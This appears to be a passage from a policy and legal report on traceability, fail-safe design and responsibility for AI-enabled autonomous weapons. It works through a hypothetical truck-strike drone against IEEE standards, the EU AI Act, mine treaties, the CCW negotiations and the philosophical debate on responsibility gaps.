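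The published version seems to have kept this structure. IEEE's summary describes testable levels and the requirements a system "shall" meet to satisfy each one. IEEE's article on the standard lists the same five groups, with slightly different names, and five levels for each, from minimally acceptable to stringent. The working group therefore seems to have filled the empty top level for users between July 2021, when the paper on the draft came out, and the board's approval that December. It may have reworded other levels too, so anyone drafting a contract should take the wording from the published text rather than the draft.

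Weapons appear to fall within the standard's scope. The summary applies the standard to all autonomous systems, with a focus on those that could cause harm, and neither names nor excludes weapons. The draft lists drones as an example and defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself, with varying degrees of human intervention. The truck drone would count under this definition even though an operator chose the target. Software that ranks targets at a headquarters would also count, although the Pentagon's directive leaves such software out.

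The standard doesn't cover the transparency of one system to another, though it does cover how the parts of a single system interact. This exclusion could matter for swarms. If a scout drone had labelled the truck and passed the label to the drone that struck it, the standard would cover that message only if the tester treated the two drones as one system.

The working group meant 7001 as an "umbrella" from which others could develop versions for cars, medicine and other fields. A version for weapons could set minimum levels and add what the general scale lacks, such as a record of the operator's screen. IEEE lists no active projects for the group that wrote 7001, so another group would have to write that version.

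### Assessing a system and specifying one

The draft sets out two procedures. In a System Transparency Assessment, an assessor records the evidence for an existing system's score in each group. In a System Transparency Specification, a designer or buyer decides which levels a new system must reach.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the assessment with a fictional robot teddy bear called RoboTED, which has cameras for eyes and talks to children over the internet. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found that the bear kept no event log, so nobody could properly investigate an accident. The transparency assessment assumes that the bear's designers have since added a logger, which gives the bear level 2 for investigators.

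They illustrate the specification with a fictional company that wants to sell cleaning robots to hospitals. The company writes down the levels it needs, drafts a product specification from them and checks the draft for ethical risks using the British standard BS 8611. It repeats the process until the robot is feasible and deals with the risks. It also has to explain the levels it leaves out. It stops at level 3 for investigators because the robot has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn.

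The truck drone can go through both procedures. In this example, its maker has certified quality management, supplies a manual and test documents, and stores video, commands and steering data in its own format. The drone and its scores are hypothetical.

| Group | Teddy bear, assessed | Hospital cleaner, specified | Truck drone, assessed | Truck drone, specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 3, 4 |
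| Public and bystanders | 1 | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 | 2 | At least 4 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

As built, the armed drone gives investigators no more information than the teddy bear does. Its maker could not use the cleaning company's argument to excuse this, because the drone learned its most dangerous behaviour, labelling trucks, in training. The new specification therefore includes the reasons for decisions (level 4) and the tools to read them (level 5), so that a military prosecutor would depend less on the manufacturer's engineers.

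The zero for the public is harder to accept, because the people in the truck belong to this group. An attacking drone can't announce itself to the people it is about to hit, so it fails the group's lowest level, as any realistic design would. The armed forces could still publish what their drones record and how long they keep it, so that the family would know what to ask for. This wouldn't warn anyone under attack.

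Parts of the specification may be unachievable, because level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators both depend on a reliable way of stating a neural network's reasons. Winfield and colleagues argue that assessing such systems is worthwhile even when they score badly, because the assessment shows where they fall short. That seems right when a ministry is buying a drone. If it asks for level 4 and the maker can offer only level 3, the ministry at least knows before the purchase that an investigator may never learn why the drone labelled a truck as military.

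### Fail-safe design and ethical requirements

Nothing in the profile shows whether anyone can stop the drone. It could reach the highest level for investigators without having an abort command.

IEEE dealt with stopping in a separate project, 7009, started in 2017. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists the draft standard as a practical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. The standard was meant to cover both semi-autonomous and autonomous systems, so it would apply to the truck drone whether the operator picked out the truck or told the drone to find one.

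It is hard to decide what counts as safe for a weapon. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a paper by the TAID Working Group for the European Defence Agency, describes in an annex a drone much like the one in the truck case. Its operator sits several kilometres behind the front. She can guide the drone onto an armoured vehicle by hand or let its software fly the final approach. A colleague has just lost his drone because the link failed during a manual attack. She switches on the autonomous mode and confirms the target. The video cuts out when the drone is still several hundred metres from the vehicle. She would not know that the drone hit the vehicle if a second drone were not filming from above.

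The software worked as designed, keeping the drone useful under jamming. But the working group notes that once the link is gone, nobody can abort the attack, and the operator can't tell whether the drone is still flying towards the target. It also notes that the drone's AI can't distinguish friendly vehicles from enemy ones. The group lists several possible responses to losing the link, including continuing, abandoning the mission, hovering until the link returns and self-destructing.

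It concludes that people must set the rules before launch, an approach it calls "human-before-the-loop". Engineers with a good fail-safe standard could make any of those responses dependable, but a military authority has to choose which one to use.

IEEE 7000 is meant to bring such choices into the open early in the design. IEEE (2021) describes a process in which an organisation consults selected stakeholders, identifies and ranks their ethical values, and traces those values through the plan for how people will use the system, the requirements, and a design based on ethical risks. This tracing runs forwards from a value to a feature, whereas an investigator traces backwards from an outcome.

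For the truck drone, the process might start with the value that an operator who notices a mistake should be able to correct it. In the plan for use, this becomes a rule that the operator can call off an attack during the final run. If the drone covers 60 metres in the two seconds it needs to receive the command and turn away, the requirement might be that the drone shall carry out an abort command received at any distance beyond 60 metres from the target. An investigator could later compare the drone with that requirement and find out who had agreed to any change.

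The result depends heavily on whom the organisation selects. A manufacturer can easily consult officers and operators, but it would struggle to consult civilians in a district that its customer may one day attack, even though they have the most reason to care about the 60 metres. IEEE 7000, which became an international standard in 2022, also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms, such as the classifier, to reflect ethical values (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022).

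### IEEE's defence framework

IEEE has also published a white paper specifically for military systems, *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (October 2024), which covers the whole life of an autonomous system. It is meant to help people identify the technical points that matter for meeting legal requirements and work out which humans are responsible and accountable. Because it is a white paper, it sets no requirements that a manufacturer could claim to have met.

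*A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) describes the framework as dividing a system's life into nine stages, with five activities that people should repeat at every stage. The framework also addresses who should be responsible and accountable at each stage. The paper condenses it into four stages and keeps three of the activities: checking the legal and policy requirements, preparing the people involved, and assessing risks. The table gives the main tasks in the condensed version, along with a decision from the truck case that somebody would have to be responsible for.

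| Stage | Main tasks | A decision in the truck case |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Set the system's purpose and limits, identify the laws that apply, decide who needs training, make a first risk assessment | Whether the drone may attack civilian types of vehicle at all |
| Design | Write detailed requirements for each platform, look for conflicts between rules, add technical risks | Whether to include a recorder, and when an abort must still work |
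| Develop | Build the system, test it together with its operators, demonstrate legal compliance, reassess the risks | How many of the trucks in the test pictures should be civilian |
| Deploy | Bring the system into operations and maintain it | When errors in one district justify grounding the fleet |

This addresses a weakness in rules that focus on the moment of attack. After the strike on the truck, investigators would naturally focus on the operator who approved it. But an engineer may have chosen unrealistic test pictures two years earlier, and a manager may have decided that a recorder was too heavy. If the programme had recorded an owner for each decision, investigators could question those people as well.

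Assaad and Hepworth add their own requirement that programmes keep records, logs and key decisions from every phase. They apply their model to an imagined command system in which software proposes actions against possible threats. If the commander makes no decision, the system does nothing further. If an attack instead went ahead unless somebody objected, a record of the commander's silence would look much like a record of consent.

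The white paper builds on *Ethically Aligned Design*, a series of IEEE reports to which more than 700 experts contributed. A 2017 version, which IEEE released for public discussion, was more direct about weapons. It recommended that automated weapons have audit trails to help guarantee accountability and control, and that learning systems be able to explain their decisions to operators. The same initiative later led to IEEE 7001, whose scale could be used to grade such audit trails.

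### Civil logging rules and their military gap

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these ideas legal duties for high-risk civilian systems. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12), and providers must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months (Article 19). Article 14 requires designers to give the people who oversee a system a stop button or similar way to bring it to a safe halt. It also requires measures to keep those people aware of automation bias.

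The Act sets a minimum for every high-risk system but has no scale for comparing logs. IEEE 7001 provides a detailed scale, though it sets almost no minimum of its own. Combining the two would make a reasonable rule for the truck drone.

However, the Act doesn't apply to it, because Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a civilian police force used the truck classifier to search traffic footage, the word "exclusively" means the exclusion wouldn't cover that use, and the software might need a log that it doesn't need on an armed drone.

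A technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets out what explanations should achieve for more groups than IEEE lists, including auditors, regulators and the subjects of a system. The TAID Working Group's annex lists civilians near the target as subjects. A separate project, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging by AI systems. A common logging format could be useful to drone makers because the IEEE draft requires one at level 3 for investigators.

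The TAID Working Group calls for agreed standards across the whole life of military AI systems, partly so that different countries measure and test them in the same way. The drone operator in its example had almost no information when she chose the autonomous mode. The group suggests giving her an estimate of how likely the drone is to track and hit its target in the current conditions, such as dust. For the truck drone, an equivalent would be a warning that most trucks in the district are civilian and that a score of 0.82 is often wrong there. The software could give that warning without anyone understanding how the network produced the score.

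None of these civil texts binds a defence ministry on its own, but a ministry could make one binding with a line in a contract, such as "the drone shall reach level 4 for accident investigators under IEEE 7001". A tester could fail a drone on that requirement far more easily than on a promise that relevant personnel can audit it.

Such a requirement could still conflict with anti-tamper protection. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge the tension between transparency and security. Scoring transparency separately for each group eases it, because a ministry can require full access for investigators without giving it to anyone else.

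## Treaty supporters: traceability and control as legal duties

A ministry that requires a recorder in one contract can leave it out of the next, and in wartime it may have strong reasons to. The ICRC, the campaign group Human Rights Watch and many governments therefore want a treaty that would make human control and traceability legal duties. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating one. The law on mines offers a precedent. For more than a century it has required some mines to disarm themselves and armed forces to keep track of where they laid them.

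### Mines that must disarm themselves

The 1907 Hague convention on naval contact mines contains three rules on stopping weapons. A mine without an anchor must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo must do so once it misses. None of these weapons can depend on a signal from an operator, so each needs a built-in way to become harmless.

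The convention also requires navies to tell others where their mines are, which they can do only if they keep a record of where they laid them. If a navy stops watching its anchored mines, it must warn shipowners and governments about the area as soon as military needs permit. When the war ends, it must give its former enemy the position of any mines it anchored off that enemy's coast.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied the duty to warn in *Nicaragua v. United States*. It found that the United States had broken customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, by laying mines at Nicaraguan ports without disclosing their location. The United States rejected the judgment, and the rule provided no means of enforcing it.

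The main rules for land mines are in the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A side that uses remotely delivered mines, which aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, must record the coordinates of the estimated area, the number and types of mines, the date and time, and how long the mines take to self-destruct. It must keep copies at a level of command where they are likely to be safe. After the fighting, it must give the other side and the UN Secretary-General its records for areas it no longer controls, which makes the minefield auditable as well as traceable in this report's terms.

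Scattered anti-personnel mines must also disarm themselves in two ways. A mechanism blows the mine up, and a back-up makes it inoperable if that fails, for example because a battery runs down. For 1,000 such mines, the limits work out as follows:

- No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, so at most 100 mines are left.
- No more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days, so the back-up has to disable at least 99 of those 100.

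These limits govern how manufacturers design and build the mines, so they don't guarantee that any particular minefield will meet them. If each mine has exactly a one in 1,000 chance of still working on day 120, independently of the others, a field of 1,000 will contain one live mine on average, and about a quarter of such fields will contain two or more.

A tester can reject a weapon under a rule that sets a failure rate and a deadline. For the truck drone, such a rule might allow no more than one in 1,000 drones to continue an attack two seconds after receiving an abort command. The comparison with mines is limited because a mine's timer works without a radio link, while an abort command needs one. Mine law also provides no model for explaining an AI system's decisions. A minefield record shows what soldiers laid and where, but it doesn't need to explain why a mine went off when someone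 stepped on it.

Still, the precedent is awkward for the treaty's opponents. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) names Russia, the United States, India and Israel as mainly responsible for blocking negotiations on autonomous weapons, and all four are parties to Amended Protocol II.

### Why supporters want binding rules

Human Rights Watch opposed voluntary measures at the 2021 conference because it expected them to enable widespread development and use of autonomous weapons. An American proposal for a code of conduct, which would have shaped how states built these weapons without banning any, attracted little support.

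A ministry can rewrite a directive in the middle of a war, but a state can leave the CCW only with a year's notice. If the state is fighting an armed conflict when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The same rule would apply to a new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons.

Governments can still leave treaties or stop applying them. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left the separate treaty that completely bans anti-personnel mines, and Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending that treaty during its war with Russia, although its text does not provide for suspension. But these governments had to act openly and notify others, whereas a programme manager who deletes a logging requirement does neither.

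The laws of war require commanders to judge distinction, proportionality and precautions for each attack, but they don't fix how large an attack may be. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, warned that armed forces might interpret "an attack" more and more broadly until human legal judgment became meaningless. If a commander could treat a month of strikes on military trucks across a district as one attack, a single approval would cover all of them. A decision log would record that approval accurately, but an investigator would learn very little from it about the strike on any particular truck.

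The group's proposed remedy included predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the potential for timely intervention, and accountability. The ICRC has since tied similar requirements to existing law. International humanitarian law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker cannot limit. Attackers can limit a weapon's effects only if they can foresee how it will behave. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC therefore treats predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability as ways to put this ban into practice.

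I find the argument strongest for predictability and reliability, which bear on what a commander can foresee.

 Traceability helps mainly after an attack, by showing which data or software version to correct before the next one.

Supporters also point out that civilian machines already face such demands, and that it would be odd to expect less of weapons. A working paper for the Geneva talks, *CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.7* (2019), noted that industry standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set stringent requirements for human supervision, predictability, and deactivation or a fail-safe.

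The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law by banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian truck that soldiers have taken over is military only by use, so the treaty would prohibit sending an autonomous drone to look for one. This limit would prevent many mistakes like the one in the truck case without requiring anyone to explain how a neural network produced its output.

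### The text negotiated in Geneva

The CCW's member states assigned the drafting to a Group of Governmental Experts. It met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to agree on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists versions from December 2025 and from June, July and early September 2026. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

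According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a system able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch states for the record that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters. He also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation that personnel have identified, from a class of targets within which the system chooses.

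A drone sent to find any military truck would fall within this definition. If the truck drone has a search mode, it has the capability, but a person had picked out the truck on this flight, so governments could reasonably disagree about whether the rules would apply to the strike.

#### Human control

The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The adopted report refers to "control and human judgment". The new order matters because "human" now applies only to judgment. Israel had objected that the old phrase suggested continuing human control while a weapon operates, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 1 September debate. On the same day, Human Rights Watch urged states to link "human" to both words in its *Convention on Conventional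 Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

The ICRC told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. For example, a commander might control the effects of a drone that hunts for trucks by limiting it to a small area that scouts had just checked for civilians.

The report also narrowed the range of law that control must help uphold. The December draft referred to international law generally. Human Rights Watch says the final text covers only international humanitarian law, while In den Bosch described the law covered as international law "applicable in armed conflict". The difference could matter to the truck victims' family if they wanted to rely on human rights law, which can require states to investigate deaths.

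#### Limits on operation and deactivation

Under the December draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. The Chair softened the wording during the last week of talks. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning safeguards into options, and the ICRC asked the Chair to restore the reference to the number of engagements, as the United Nations transcript shows. Canada, by contrast, denied that the measures were existing or cumulative obligations.

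The December clause on stopping weapons also had a gap. Under it, weapons should allow timely deactivation "and/or" contain a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises them, so a drone with a self-destruct timer but no abort command would comply. The clause set no deadline or failure rate either, which made it much weaker than the rule for scattered mines.

Human Rights Watch asked states on 1 September to keep both the operating limits and the ability to deactivate. Neither is on its list of the cuts in the final report, which suggests both were kept in some form.

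#### Investigation and accountability

The December draft was firmest on accountability and investigation. It said that states "must" ensure individual accountability and "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations. An investigation can hardly be effective without records, so this clause offered the best legal basis for a decision log, even though it did not mention one. Because the mechanisms only had to be internal, the clause would have let a military investigate itself.

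On 3 September, In den Bosch cut the investigation paragraph back to what he called the essence so that it would not interfere in internal matters, according to the United Nations transcript. When he later presented the adopted report, he said it included measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That summary gives the family no particular reason to expect access to a log.

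Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text removed references to design and development. That omission could do more damage than the softer wording on investigations, because a recorder has to be designed into the drone.

The word "must" in the report is less binding than it sounds. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated that every "must" only reflected obligations each state already had, and that the report created no new ones. Other states may read the text differently, but no court could treat the report as a treaty.

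### Did the final text drop traceability?

Human Rights Watch says the adopted report removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The drafting history supports this claim, with one qualification.

| Text | Treatment of the four terms |
|---|---|
| 2024 draft | Effects "must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" |
| December 2025 draft | None of the terms; effects that people can adequately anticipate and control |
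| July 2026 draft | All four terms, in paragraph 39(c) |
| 3 September 2026 revision | Predictable, reliable and traceable, with explainability in a lesser position |
| Report adopted on 4 September 2026 | None of the terms, according to Human Rights Watch |

The 2024 wording comes from Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, which also records Russia's strong opposition to it. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that by January 2026 participants were complaining that the agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The July draft restored the terms. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 3 September, Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three.

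Negotiators therefore removed four terms that had appeared in the July draft but never in the December one. Consistent with this, In den Bosch used none of the terms in his own summary, which described the risk measures as resting on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions.

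"Can be understood" is a weak substitute for "traceable". A commander might understand in general that the truck classifier makes more mistakes where most trucks are civilian, but that would not help an investigator find the frame, the score and the software version behind one strike.

Keeping the word "traceable" might not have settled much either. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, the United Kingdom told the group that the word generally means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. The British delegation suggested referring only to explainability. Under the British definition of "traceable", a state could have applied the word to the truck drone without recording who approved the strike. A treaty meant to secure a decision log would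 have to list the log's contents, as Amended Protocol II does for mines.

### The review conference leaves legal force open

The report then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reported. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A majority wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one.

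Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one immediately, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) stresses that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons in the meantime.

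The CCW works by consensus, so a single determined opponent can block negotiations, even though 70 of its 128 parties supported them by September. Human Rights Watch has suggested a separate process, like those that produced the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Supporters could then write stronger rules on records and control, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. If supporters remain in the CCW, they may get a text that those states accept because it requires little of them. The current mandate runs until late 2028, and any protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

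### The 2023 Political Declaration

The main alternative to a treaty is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration is not binding, and its measures are worded with "should".

Parts of it are nevertheless closer to what an investigator needs than the Geneva report is. It calls on states to develop military AI with methods, data sources and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit, and to have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The wording resembles that of the Pentagon's principles and has the same weaknesses.

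The declaration also covers all military AI, including software that ranks targets for a person to approve, while the Geneva text covers only weapons that can select and engage targets themselves. Only the voluntary declaration would therefore cover a headquarters program that recommended the truck, even if the proposed treaty became binding.

### Weapons reviews and the records they need

An existing treaty already requires its parties to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026).

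Article 36 does not mention records, but in practice a lawyer can't judge whether using the truck drone would be lawful without them. That depends on how often and in what surroundings the classifier mislabels civilian trucks, and on whether an operator can still abort. A useful review file would hold the software version, the test results, the mix of trucks in the test pictures and any conditions the lawyers attached. If the lawyers had approved the drone based on tests in which half the trucks were military, a commander could see from the file that nobody had reviewed it for a district where one truck in twenty was military.

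Reviewers can also use the file as a baseline. The December draft called for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Suppose engineers retrain the classifier, and the share of civilian trucks it labels as military falls from 4 to 3 per cent overall but rises from 4 to 9 per cent in snow. Because the overall rate improved, reviewers would need the old version's results for each kind of weather to see that the drone had become more dangerous in snow.

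Retraining makes this hard to sustain. Wood and Hamilton point out that small changes to a dataset can shift a model's behaviour considerably, and that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that they can review systems during development. This could produce a record for every version, although advisers who work with a company daily may find it harder to reject its product.

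The duty may also extend beyond weapons. Because the 2026 definition covers components "operating together", EJIL: Talk! raises the question of whether sensors and analysis software that only supply data to an autonomous weapon might also need a review. If so, a scout drone that passed the label "military truck" to the weapon would need its own review file.

Ukraine told the Geneva group that some parties to the protocol have no effective review procedure, while some states outside it do. Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish its findings, and the December draft only encouraged states to exchange their practices. The truck victims' family might therefore never learn whether a review had taken place. An investigator with access to the review file could establish what the military knew about the classifier before the drone took off, but would need a decision log to find out what happened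 during the flight.

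## Critics: records cannot restore responsibility that opacity removes

Suppose the military gives the investigator everything it has on the truck strike: the frames, the score, the approval, the review file and every weight in the network. Some philosophers would argue that the investigator may still find nobody to blame, because it is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. If the system was so opaque that nobody had enough control or foresight, then nobody is responsible for the death, even if the log is perfect.

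### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, first describes how people assign blame for ordinary machines. The manufacturer explains in a manual what the machine will do, and so transfers control to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns the house down with a working candle is to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

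Occasionally nobody is to blame. For example, a technician steering a Mars rover from Earth with a 20-minute radio delay may lose it in a hole during a sandstorm.

Matthias argues that machines that learn while they work make such cases common. He imagines a Mars rover that stores images of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was and uses this data to choose its route. When it falls into a hole, the operator can say that the rover chose the route. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the choice depended on images the rover collected on Mars. Neither could have learned from a manual what the rover would do. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face "a responsibility gap, which cannot be bridged by traditional concepts of responsibility ascription".

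A log would not close this gap. It might contain the exact image that misled the rover, but the programmer still could not have known about that image in advance.

The truck drone fits the argument less well because its classifier stopped learning before delivery. Matthias calls neural networks black boxes, but he accepts that people can test them with sample inputs. By testing the classifier on enough covered trucks, engineers could discover that canvas covers raise the score, even if they can't explain why. People can often foresee errors they can't explain, and opacity is a poor excuse for an error they could have foreseen.

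Matthias replies that a statistical fact about a machine doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. This is his weakest step, because people often deserve blame for taking statistical risks. A driver who knows that the brakes fail one time in fifty is to blame when they cause a crash, even though nobody could have known on which journey they would fail. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without a proper warning. He sets this aside as "a different point", although the truck victims' family might well consider it the main one.

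### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued from this problem against any use of autonomous weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. Otherwise, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

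He imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He considers three candidates for blame and rejects each:

- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it may also make choices they could not predict, and Sparrow compares them to the parents of grown-up children.
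- The commander sent the weapon into action, but the order did not determine which target it chose.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow accepts that officers are responsible for how existing weapons behave, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible when shells land off target. He thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be blamed for "actions over which they had no control". He likens such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control but too immature to answer for what they do.

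The truck drone is closer to artillery on Sparrow's own account, because the operator picked the truck. But he doesn't think human approval solves the problem permanently, because he expects faster combat and jammed links to push armed forces into dropping it. He also describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the display is wrong. The operator who saw the label "military" on the truck was in much the same position.

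*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later reply in the journal that published Sparrow's paper, says that his argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

### What commanders and states still answer for

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers can also be used against him. If a commander sent ten-year-olds with rifles into a village and later said he could not control them, few people would excuse him, because he did wrong by sending fighters he could not control. A commander who releases a drone over a district without knowing how it behaves there is open to the same charge.

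This kind of blame attaches to the decision to deploy the weapon and may not extend to each death. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, notes that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. He thinks courts are unlikely to try a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, he writes, the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". They had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

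However, the critics give too little weight to the way errors become easier to foresee as records build up. The first time the truck classifier mistakes a canvas-topped lorry for a military one, everyone may be surprised. If the logs show six such mistakes in a fortnight, a commander who sends the drone over the same district in the third week can't call the seventh unforeseeable. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no notice before the harm occurs. Logs from earlier missions can provide that notice if someone reads them and tells the commander.

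The law treats states differently from individuals. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, whatever a state's armed forces do counts as the state's own conduct. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that if a military command fields an autonomous system, it makes no difference who or what carried out the action. A government could not escape responsibility for the truck by saying that the drone chose it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has built on this idea by proposing "war torts", under which states rather than individuals would answer for harm from autonomous weapons.

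State responsibility could get the family compensation, but it would not give them a person who accepts responsibility and explains the decision, as Sparrow demands. The family would also have to show that the strike broke the law, and the state could reply that it took every feasible precaution and made an honest mistake. The evidence for and against that claim would be in the state's own files. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* observes that a state could meet every evidentiary requirement of international law internally and still disclose nothing to its own public.

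### How the operator ends up with the blame

After a death, the person nearest the machine is easy to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

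One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the flight computer handed control to the pilots with fewer protections than usual. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. When the aircraft's angle to the airflow became extreme, the computer classed its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

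Searchers found the flight recorders in 2011, and the official report described a combination of causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training and responses. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish found a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. News outlets repeatedly showed a video of the safety driver glancing down just before the impact, and soon treated her as the cause. The local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, investigators said in a preliminary report that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking was also off whenever Uber's software was driving.

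Good records existed in both cases, and investigators eventually used them to give a fuller account. But the Uber video drew attention to the driver because it showed her and not the software. A level 2 log under the draft IEEE scale would create the same problem in the truck case. It would prove the operator's approval but need not show the label that prompted it, so it could leave the operator worse off than having no log.

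Elish doesn't claim that this always happens, and a few well-known accidents can't show how common it is. Her own counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The public didn't hear about them until nearly two years after the first. By then, months of inquiries had placed the fault with the manufacturer, and the operators escaped most of the blame. Operators can also deserve some blame. Elish accepts that the control-room staff at Three Mile Island made the 1979 nuclear accident worse, although poor instruments misled them. The record of an approval may not show whether the truck drone's operator exercised real judgment or fell into automation bias.

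### Tracking and tracing

The critics' argument depends on how much control is enough. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions that a system must meet.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so that its behaviour would change if the facts were different. One cited example of failure is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A truck classifier that reacts to dirt tracks fails in the same way, even when its answer happens to be right.

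The log of a single strike can't establish that the tracking condition was met, because it records only what happened and the condition also concerns what would have happened in other circumstances. But the log does preserve real scenes, so testers could edit the dirt track out of the stored frame, run the classifier again and see whether the score falls.

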